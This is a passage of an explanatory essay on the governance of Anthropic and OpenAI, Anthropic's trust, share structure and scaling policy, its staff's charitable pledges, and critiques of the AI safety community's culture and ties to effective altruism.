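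### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI's structure from the inside and chose a different one. Their company has been a public benefit corporation since 2021. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained the advantage in an Associated Press report, which Boston 25 News ran as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. He said directors of a public benefit corporation can consider more than the price when someone offers to buy it, whereas Twitter's directors had a duty to shareholders to accept Musk's high offer, even if they thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum.

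They are free to do so, but nobody outside the company can make them. Under Delaware law, the directors owe no duty to the people the public purpose is meant to help, so someone harmed by an AI system can't sue them for neglecting that purpose. Anthropic acknowledged that this status was not enough by itself, and in 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The trust has places for five trustees who own no Anthropic shares. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing and lets the trustees choose some of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that it serves a purpose and has no beneficiaries in the usual sense. The trust could at first choose one of five directors, then two, then three. After the board grew to seven, the trust could choose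 four.

Anthropic picked the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the trustees have chosen their successors. The first group included Zach Robinson, who then ran Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano. Of that group, only Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, remains. By July 2026 the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in thezvi, says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. These trustees may be better at running institutions than OpenAI's directors were in 2023, but slower to recognise a technical danger.

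During OpenAI's crisis, investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he said it could not. He had some grounds, because the trustees can replace directors but can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a failsafe, while Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch. The required majority rises over time, but Anthropic had not published the figure when they wrote their paper.

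*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an outside reading of the company's charter, concludes that Anthropic cannot take away the trust's powers as long as the Class T stock exists. That helps little if shareholders can rewrite the trust that holds the stock. Fried and Reiter think shareholders would hesitate to do so when humanity was really in danger, and would mostly use this power against unreasonable trustees. But the trustees and the shareholders would probably disagree about how great the danger was. In 2023, OpenAI's board thought it was defending humanity, while most of the company's employees and investors thought the board was being unreasonable.

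### Who can outvote the trust?

Anthropic changed the balance again before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders hold this share through a company called Founder LLC, where each has one vote. Four founders who agree can therefore outvote all the public shareholders.

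The founders also gained some power over the trust's majority on the board:

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust alone |
| 3 | Shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1 percent of the votes |
| 1 | The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee |

The founders will probably control the nominating committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits. If the trustees wanted a board that would dismiss her brother, Dario, they could replace three of the seven directors at once, but they would need a fourth vote. It would have to come from one of the three directors the founders had helped elect as shareholders, or from the seventh director, whom the committee could stop the trustees from removing. If those four sided with Dario, he would keep his job by four votes to three.

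Even before these changes, the trust's majority was less independent than it looked. Fried and Reiter list the four directors who held its seats in April 2026, and one was Daniela Amodei, the company's president, so the trustees had given a company executive a seat meant for overseeing management.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees receive Class E shares, which let them vote on a few matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Anthropic's staff may be able to defeat the trust by voting, much as OpenAI's staff defeated their board by threatening to leave, although most of the votes will belong to people who have promised to give away much of their wealth.

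Fried told the New York Times that the changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally altering how the company is governed (reprinted in The Irish Times as *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026). The changes do protect Anthropic from shareholders who want faster growth. In the filing, Anthropic tells investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. But the protection depends on the founders, who own billions of dollars' worth of shares. Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, said the founders are ultimately accountable to themselves. The trust was supposed to avoid this by giving power to people with no money at stake.

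The founders' control is temporary. Once most of them have left, the Class F share will disappear and the trust will have more power. The directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This will make a hostile takeover harder. But if AGI arrives within the few years that Amodei expects, the founders will still be in charge when the most important decisions are made.

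### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's other safeguard was its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it published in September 2023 and based on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Under the policy, Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached a threshold and stronger protection against theft and misuse wasn't ready, the company would pause until it was.

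The policy moved the debate about pausing to before anyone had a finished product to lose. Managers under pressure to release a model can easily persuade themselves that the danger is small, but this is harder if they have already written down which test result would make them stop.

The rule had real effects in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so it applied the stricter protections for the first time, adding filters against dangerous requests and making the model harder to steal. But Anthropic complied partly by loosening the rule about a week earlier, when it narrowed the security standard to exclude some threats from its own employees.

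In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its earlier pledge to pause. Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition and quote the Wall Street Journal's report that Anthropic would stop holding back a dangerous model if a rival had released one as good or better. The company now promises to publish safety plans and risk reports, and would consider a delay mainly when it has a significant lead. It argued that if only the careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

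This is the same argument from counterfactual impact that led the founders to start the company, and it has some force. If a rival's model already gives terrorists the same help, holding Claude back prevents little harm. Earlier versions of the policy also had an exception for a race with a reckless competitor. But the new condition removes the pledge where it would matter most, when two labs are level with each other. Both could believe that their next models were too dangerous, and neither would have to stop. A promise to pause if the other lab also paused would be more useful to them, and Amodei proposed roughly that to the whole industry that September.

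The rewrite was also an early test of the trust. Under the policy, the board approved changes after consulting the trustees, who could not veto them. No trustee is known to have objected in public. They may have agreed with the reasoning or changed the new policy in private.

### What happened under pressure

| Safeguard | What it was meant to prevent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charity board | Investors or managers putting profit above humanity | It dismissed Altman, and staff and investors reversed the decision in five days |
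| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | A reckless race at the end | Nobody has invoked it, and the 2026 principles omit it |
| OpenAI's profit cap | Investors keeping most of the wealth from AGI | OpenAI removed it before the profits came near the limit |
| Anthropic's trust | Directors answering only to shareholders | It has had no open conflict with management, and the founders have gained a say over its fourth seat |
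| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Releasing a model before the protections were ready | It brought stricter protections in 2025, and Anthropic dropped it in 2026 |

No court struck down any of these safeguards. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it lost because researchers could take their knowledge to Microsoft. In the other cases, the companies changed their own rules when following them became expensive or seemed likely to. Founders can create a structure that investors can't overrule, but the company will still need more money from those investors and work from its engineers.

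Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's trustees influence decisions quietly or have little influence, because both would look equally calm. The company's defenders can say that the trust has not failed and that its trustees are doing better than OpenAI's directors, who nearly destroyed their company in 2023, and they may be right. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic now has far more to lose than OpenAI had in 2023, because investors valued it at more than $1.4 trillion when it went public.

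Even a trust that worked perfectly would govern only one company. Fried and Reiter expect competitors without guardians to take up any profitable work that a company with guardians abandons, so they see little benefit to society unless most of the industry adopts guardians. That looks unlikely. Sutskever and Murati both started AI companies after leaving OpenAI, and Gioino reports that neither adopted a guardian structure.

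## How close are the labs' people to the movement today?

Anthropic has closer ties to effective altruism than any other frontier lab, but its leaders say they don't belong to the movement. "I don't identify with that terminology," its president, Daniela Amodei, said in a 2025 Wired article. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the principles that guide Claude's behaviour, says effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization." *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes both women and reports that Dario Amodei has also insisted in interviews that he is not a member.

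Sam Altman has been harsher, calling effective altruism an incredibly flawed movement in 2023, according to the Wall Street Journal. In 2024 he signed the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett and the Gateses started in 2010 to persuade the very rich to give away most of their fortunes. Kommersant's *Миллиардер, не филантроп, плейбой* points out that nobody checks whether signers keep their word. They can also give to any cause, so Altman's signature is not evidence of his view of effective altruism.

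The denials are weak evidence on their own. FTX had made the movement's name an embarrassment, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while President Trump's allies attacked it over its ties to the movement. But the denials may also be sincere, since people can share a movement's ideas without feeling part of it. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes Shanil Wijesinghe, who attended the movement's New York conference that October, calling it "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement." If he is right, how people use their money and time is better evidence of their closeness to the movement than what they call themselves.

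### The 10 percent pledge

Dario Amodei signed Giving What We Can's pledge in 2010, when he was a graduate student, and is number 43 on its list. Madata.gr reports that he described giving away a significant part of his income as fundamental to his mission of making the world better. He signed before the vote that gave effective altruism its name, which may partly explain how he can be one of its early figures and still say he isn't a member.

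Amodei's promise was about poverty. Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) explains that signers originally promised to fight poverty in developing countries. In 2014 Giving What We Can changed the wording to improving the lives of others, so that signers could also support animal welfare or work on catastrophic risks. Amodei also explained publicly how he came to give $10,000 to VillageReach, a charity that improves access to vaccines. This is good evidence that he accepted something like Singer's argument about distant strangers, but not that he was a longtermist.

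The Wall Street Journal counted at least 50 pledge signers with ties to Anthropic. Infobae describes them as current and former staff, while Madata.gr says the count also includes investors. The signers include two more of the seven founders, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, as well as Askell and Avital Balwit, Amodei's chief of staff. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) adds Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon. Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic while Coxon resigned in protest, so signing the pledge is a poor guide to what someone thinks the company should do.

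Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. Even if all 50 signers still worked there, they would be less than 1 percent of the staff, which supports Askell's remark. But Giving What We Can has only about 11,500 signers worldwide, or roughly one person in 700,000, compared with about one in 100 at Anthropic. Some of that gap would exist at any company that pays young graduates very well, though probably not most of it. The signers include three of the seven founders, so the pledge is far more common among the founders than among the rest of the staff.

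The list also misses people. Ben Mann is not among the three founders newspapers found on it, but he published a blog post in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist," according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Jared Kaplan, another founder, has recalled a car journey with Dario Amodei when they were doctoral students. In an Associated Press report carried by KSL, Kaplan said they spent it discussing the idea of "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good," which is very close to a definition of effective altruism.

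### Conferences, marriages and jobs

Early in 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. Transformer found that this was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

This is the best available comparison between the labs, because it counts employees of each lab in the same way at the same event. The numbers are small, however, and three of the Anthropic employees were recruiters, who may have gone only to hire. The conference was also in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based, while DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But OpenAI is based in San Francisco too, so location can't explain the whole difference.

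Family ties are easier to establish but harder to interpret. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic too, and Askell was once married to William MacAskill. Marriage doesn't commit anyone to a spouse's philosophy, so these relationships are better evidence of who trusts whom, and who might hear first about a job or a grant, than of what anyone believes. Karnofsky's role matters more than his marriage, because he led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

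One formal tie ended in January 2026, when Zachary Robinson, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, stopped being a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In a farewell statement that Anthropic published, he said the company was still led by people who care deeply about its mission. The newest trustee is the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, whose appointment Anthropic announced in October, a month before the company went public.

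Anthropic's founders and early hires are much closer to the movement than its average employee in 2026. They own most of the shares held by staff, so their views on charity became very important once they could sell those shares.

### What Anthropic's people have promised

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November 2026. All seven founders have pledged to give 80 percent of their shares to philanthropy. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that Anthropic describes the pledges in its prospectus as voluntary and revocable, with no fixed timing or recipients. The founders would retain voting control, because each needs to keep only 2 percent of the shares they had at the flotation.

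They can also keep the promise without any working charity receiving money soon. The prospectus allows them to use private foundations or donor-advised funds, which are accounts that give donors a tax deduction now and let them recommend grants later. The money also need not go to causes effective altruists favour. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says at least one founder plans to donate to the Trump Accounts savings programme for children.

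Anthropic has separately committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not an independent charity, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* explains. It can support non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly, but it can't use its shares for lobbying or political donations. The shares carry no votes while the fund holds them, according to thezvi.

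Lake (2026) reports in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* that shareholders have to approve the fund and that Forbes expects Clark to be one of its first managers. When Anthropic announced the fund, it promised to publish more later about how the fund would be governed. Elon Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public, which would have settled who controls them.

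Anthropic also matches the shares that employees donate. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about half of the staff take part. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company adds three shares for every one that a longer-serving employee gives and one for every share from a newer employee. An early engineer who donates $1 million in shares can send $4 million to charity. A match that generous gives someone who cares mainly about a local hospital as much reason to take part as an effective altruist has.

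### How large are the sums?

Press estimates of the value of the founders' pledge range from $38 billion to $156 billion, partly because the share price has changed and partly because reporters count different things. The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares and have pledged about 1.35 billion of them, so each $1 increase in the share price adds about $1.35 billion to the pledge's value.

In early 2026 Transformer valued the pledges at $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion and an estimate that each founder owned 1.8 percent. In October Sataua valued them at $79.4 billion, using the price of about $59 a share from the latest private funding round. The Associated Press used the flotation price of $83 a share and got $112 billion. The pledges had roughly tripled in value in less than a year, although nobody had pledged a larger share.

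TechCrunch's total of about $156 billion consists of $80 billion for the Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion for shares that employees have pledged and $53 billion for the company's match, at about $95 a share. It leaves out the founders' pledge. The match is about 2.3 times the employees' pledges, which, given the two matching rates, implies that about two-thirds of the pledged value came from longer-serving staff.

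We can put all four commitments together by multiplying the number of shares in each by the price on different days:

| Commitment | Shares | At $83 (flotation price) | At $91.88 (27 November) | At $97.17 (first day's close) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80 percent | 1.35 billion | $112 billion | $124 billion | $131 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 billion | $71 billion | $78 billion | $83 billion |
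| Company match | 0.55 billion | $46 billion | $51 billion | $53 billion |
| Employees' pledges | 0.24 billion | $20 billion | $22 billion | $24 billion |
| Total | 2.99 billion | $249 billion | $275 billion | $291 billion |

The totals would be too high if some of the founders' shares were also counted as employees' pledges. Still, three billion shares is about 18 percent of the company, close to the roughly 20 percent that Anthropic says will go to the public good.

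The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and briefly fell below $83 on 24 November. That fall cut the combined total by about $85 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014.

The value of the Public Benefit Fund depends even more on the share price. If the shares reach $124.50, 50 percent above the flotation price of $83, the board can raise the fund's stake from 5 to 7 percent of the company. With that stake, the fund would be worth about $148 billion, more than double its value at the flotation price.

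These are all paper values. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the price would probably fall if holders tried to sell three billion shares quickly. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe." Still, the money has a firmer basis than Sam Bankman-Fried's did. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* notes that this time the money comes from real companies with real revenue. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, told Transformer that even if the AI boom ends, nobody will claw back gifts of shares that employees earned legitimately.

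### Can the recipients still judge Anthropic freely?

Charities are already planning for the money. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has found investors to help it supply many more phones. Employees have invited charity representatives to Anthropic's San Francisco offices, according to Takvim.

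The conflict of interest is mild for a charity like GiveDirectly, because nobody relies on it to decide whether a new model is safe. It is more serious for safety groups. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky acknowledged on LessWrong that many employees are part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do the reviewing, so even reviewers who own no shares could depend on money from large shareholders.

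Suppose a safety group receives $10 million a year, half of it from Anthropic employees, and publishes a report that lowers the company's share price by 10 percent. If the employees reduced their gifts in proportion, the group would lose $500,000. If the report offended them and they stopped giving, it would lose $5 million. The group therefore risks losing much more by offending its donors than by lowering the share price, and it may become more cautious even if no one threatens it.

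Donors can also influence the debate by choosing which groups have the money to grow. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that industry donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities that suit their interests. According to Transformer, PauseAI and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, are unlikely to receive much of the money. Holly Elmore of PauseAI has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests."

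Elmore's accusation is hard to test, because a funder that thought protests were ineffective would also refuse to fund them. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. That is a good answer to a charge of greed, but it doesn't fully answer Elmore, because the non-profit will still have more to spend if Anthropic does well.

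But Anthropic's employees don't all think alike. Anyone there who fears AI as much as Hubinger does has a strong reason to pay for honest tests of the company's models. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, says effective altruists have learned not to rely too much on any one funder. A group with a hundred donors can risk annoying one of them, but it is less protected if all hundred work at the same company and own the same shares.

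Other reviewers have conflicts of interest too. In September Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as a partner for its embedded evaluations, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture is also sending employees to a $100 million Anthropic programme that trains engineers to use Claude in business. Accenture could therefore find it at least as hard as a non-profit would to publish bad news about Anthropic.

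Transformer printed Elmore's accusation against Coefficient Giving even though Coefficient Giving is its main source of money. The article discloses this funding and says that Kaufman has donated to Transformer's publisher. Such disclosures let readers allow for possible bias, though readers still can't know which articles a publication decided not to write.

Donors could give recipients more freedom by selling their shares first, then funding several years of work at once with no say over the results. A donor-advised fund can reduce that freedom if the donor approves a new grant every year, since the recipient then has to keep the donor happy. The pressure to please donors may be greatest before the gifts arrive, because many safety groups won't know whether any donor plans to fund them until the sale restrictions end in spring 2027.

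## What do critics say about the culture, and what are the replies?

Less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, Wired published Timnit Gebru's article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. Gebru, a computer scientist, had co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about the harms of large language models. She says Google fired her and Google says she resigned, according to TIME's *Timnit Gebru*. In the article, she argued that a few billionaires had funded a field devoted to preventing a hypothetical apocalypse, and that their money had helped build systems that were already hurting people.

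### People harmed now

Gebru had measured some of the harms herself. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested three companies' programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. A year later Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it left out many Black patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those picked from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

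Other harms come from surveillance and from the work of making AI. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting because face recognition software had wrongly matched him to a picture of the thief. Time reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour reading descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a safety filter for ChatGPT.

People in AI safety rarely deny any of this, but they disagree with Gebru about what should come first. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once we are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter." *Whose Safety?*, a 2026 paper by Silva and Serena Oduro, quotes this remark and tries to measure how far the research field shares Tegmark's priorities.

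Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from about 35 a year (0.5 percent of the total) to about 1,290 (6.4 percent) and overtook ethics papers. Of the safety papers, 11 percent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

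Part of this result comes from the sorting rules, which allowed each paper only one class. The definition of ethics research included discrimination, while that of safety research listed dangers such as misuse and loss of control, so a paper about racism in a chatbot would normally count as ethics. The figures also don't show that safety research took anything away from ethics research, because the conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020.

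The companies' policies are better evidence for Gebru's side. According to Silva, safety frameworks like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy focus on weapons, hacking and loss of control, and most, with exceptions such as Nvidia's and Cohere's, have no trigger for discrimination. Under most of these frameworks, a model could give Black borrowers worse advice without triggering extra review, although anti-discrimination law would still apply.

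Concern about extinction can displace these problems only if the two compete for something, and they don't seem to compete for the public's worry. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more than catastrophe did.

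It's harder to say whether safety and fairness research compete for money and staff. If Dustin Moskovitz had not funded alignment research, he would probably have bought more malaria nets, so fairness research lost little from his choice. But a researcher who takes a well-paid safety job can't spend that year auditing hiring software, and governments also have limited time. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. In Washington, both causes faced stronger competition from innovation. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, points out that when a bipartisan group of senators published its plan for AI, the headlines were about its focus on innovation.

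Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, think one of the main causes of the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics is a disagreement about facts. People in AI safety generally expect that somebody will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while people in AI ethics think this is extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future. If the risk is large, even a small cut in it would save millions of lives in expectation, but someone who thinks the whole risk is one in a million can't believe that reducing it would save that many.

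AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers also have different values. Safety researchers tend to add up everyone's interests, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already worst off. For ethics researchers, a harm that keeps falling on the same people matters more than its share of the total harm.

Despite this, they want many of the same policies, such as outside checks on AI companies. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that researchers like Gebru can seem like natural allies and should get as much support as possible. It also quotes her tweet about "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit."

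### TESCREAL

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a much broader attack in the journal First Monday. They argued that seven overlapping ideologies drive the race to build AGI. Torres, who had belonged to these circles for ten years and worked on AI safety, made the acronym TESCREAL from their initials:

| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically |
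| Extropianism | A libertarian form of transhumanism that seeks unlimited growth and longer lives |
| Singularitarianism | Superintelligence will transform the world suddenly, and people should help bring this about |
| Cosmism | Humans should merge with their technology and spread through space |
| Rationalism | People should train themselves to reason better, as Yudkowsky's readers try to |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reasoning to do the most good |
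| Longtermism | Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority |

At Truthdig's event *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the acronym began as a convenience. Someone like Nick Bostrom has ties to several of these groups, and listing them all every time a new name came up became unmanageable.

The historical argument starts with eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. California alone sterilised more than 20,000 people, according to an essay from the University of Fribourg. Its author describes the British biologist Julian Huxley as an ardent eugenicist and the intellectual father of transhumanism. Huxley popularised the word in 1957 and later became president of the British Eugenics Society.

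Gebru and Torres think a second wave of eugenics began when new technology offered ways to alter people directly, without telling anyone whom to marry. They place the TESCREAL ideologies in this second wave. In their view, its members kept the earlier eugenicists' ideas about intelligence and IQ, as well as their hope of creating superior beings, which would now be enhanced humans and AGI.

Some of the evidence is more recent than Huxley. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for his 1990s email to an extropian mailing list, in which he used a racial slur and wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned the email. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom also discussed "dysgenic pressures," the possibility that humanity would become less intelligent because less intelligent people had more children, though he noted that IQ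 scores had been rising.

This is good evidence about Bostrom and his circle, but it doesn't tell us whether AI is dangerous. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also developed the statistical idea of correlation. Ronald Fisher, another eugenicist, created many of the methods scientists use to test their results. Researchers who look for racial bias in software still use both men's work, and nobody thinks this discredits the researchers' findings. Bristow and colleagues report a similar objection from researchers who say that the thesis lumps distinct ideas together and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its early advocates believed.

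The seven groups also disagree about important things. Extropians generally wanted technology to advance quickly, while many rationalists now want to stop AI development. About half of the money that effective giving organisations move goes to global health, mostly for people in poor countries, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that the movement is eugenic. A survey respondent who gives to GiveWell and has never read Bostrom is in the bundle only because effective altruism is one of the seven groups.

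Torres has conceded part of this, saying in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that many people at AI companies reject these ideologies or don't know how close they are to them. The thesis is partly about causes, since Torres thinks almost nobody would be talking about AGI today without these ideas. The early history of DeepMind gives that some support, but by 2012 companies were also competing for AI researchers for ordinary commercial reasons.

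Torres also makes an argument that doesn't depend on eugenics. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and longtermists often count our descendants as part of humanity even if they are digital minds or a new species. Torres points out that, by this definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without human extinction. Most people who hear that a company wants to prevent human extinction would be surprised to learn this, so longtermists should say clearly which meaning they intend. But the nearest danger, that an AI kills everyone in the next decade and leaves no successors worth caring about, would be extinction by either definition.

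Gebru and Torres want developers to return to building tools for particular problems. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue, told Hendrix that a system built only to diagnose disease is much easier to understand and control than one meant to answer every question. Many people who fear AGI would agree with her. The disagreement is about how much medicine and science would lose without general systems.

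### A network that judges its own work

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton began studying the AI safety field in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money was flowing into it. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they examine how the community develops and maintains itself, and conclude that its forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions reinforce one another.

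For example, a student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus club may look for a career on an effective altruism website, take a job at an AI company and then read safety research on the forums that first persuaded them. The people who evaluate the student's research may have followed the same path, funded by the same foundations. If they all share a mistaken assumption, nobody in the process has much reason to notice it.

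Ahmed told Hendrix that some forum users had suggested playing down a project's connection to effective altruism. She also described computer science professors who used Future Fund grants to take time off from teaching without asking what the funder wanted to promote. She thinks the field needs disclosure rules like those for tobacco-funded research.

Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth, so they can't say whether AI safety is unusually closed. Roytburg and Miller (2025) come closer to a comparison in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 about safety or ethics. Only 9.5 percent of those papers matched keywords from both fields. They then looked at who had co-written papers, leaving out anyone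 with only one paper.

They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. For safety researchers it was 73.5 percent, and for ethics researchers 68.2 percent. These percentages imply that out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 were between two ethics researchers and 17 were between the fields. If the same people had chosen their partners at random, about 49 would have been between the fields.

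That divide is real, but some of the paper's other results are less striking than they sound. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But when they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics", the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of this concentration would appear however the authors were labeled. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels.

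About half of the authors with two or more papers had published work that matched both sets of keywords. The three percentages fit together exactly only if the calculation leaves these authors out or assigns them to one side, and leaving them out would make the fields look further apart than they are. Counting shared authorship also misses some of the contact between the fields, since researchers can read and use each other's work without writing a paper together. And if working mostly with one's own side is a fault, the criticism applies almost as much to ethics researchers.

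Independent checking matters more to the charge than co-authorship does. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations openly. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28 percent. Even 28 percent would be low for a field whose researchers say a single mistake could be fatal.

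Members of the field can reply that they argue with each other constantly. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews with experts, describes more opposition to standard views, such as the fear of a takeover by misaligned AI, than the interviewer had expected. Funders sometimes pay for disagreement too. In 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 in prizes for essays on AI risk, though it chose both the question and the winners. One first prize of $50,000 went to an essay arguing that interest rates showed no sign that investors expected AGI soon, and a smaller prize went to an essay that put the chance of AI deceiving its makers by default below 1 percent.

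Some people inside the field have found it harder to disagree. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, published *Democratising Risk*, which criticized the field's reliance on a few people's vision of the future. Cremer wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish it, partly for fear of losing funding. The forum post *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes a different problem, in which newcomers are confused by the arguments but still come away believing the conclusion.

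AI safety researchers had good reasons to work outside universities. Universities had little interest in AGI when the field began, and their journals can take longer to publish a paper than a lab takes to replace a model. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, researchers avoided academia's problems by building their own institutions but may have given up some of its strengths as well. The belief that AI is dangerous has spread well beyond these researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the work behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about its dangers, and he reached that view without being persuaded by a campus effective altruism group.

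### Can high stakes excuse misconduct?

In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen offered Sam Bankman-Fried an imaginary bet with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would take it, with a caveat about whether the second Earth was separate from ours. When Cowen asked about playing again and again, double or nothing, Bankman-Fried was willing to continue.

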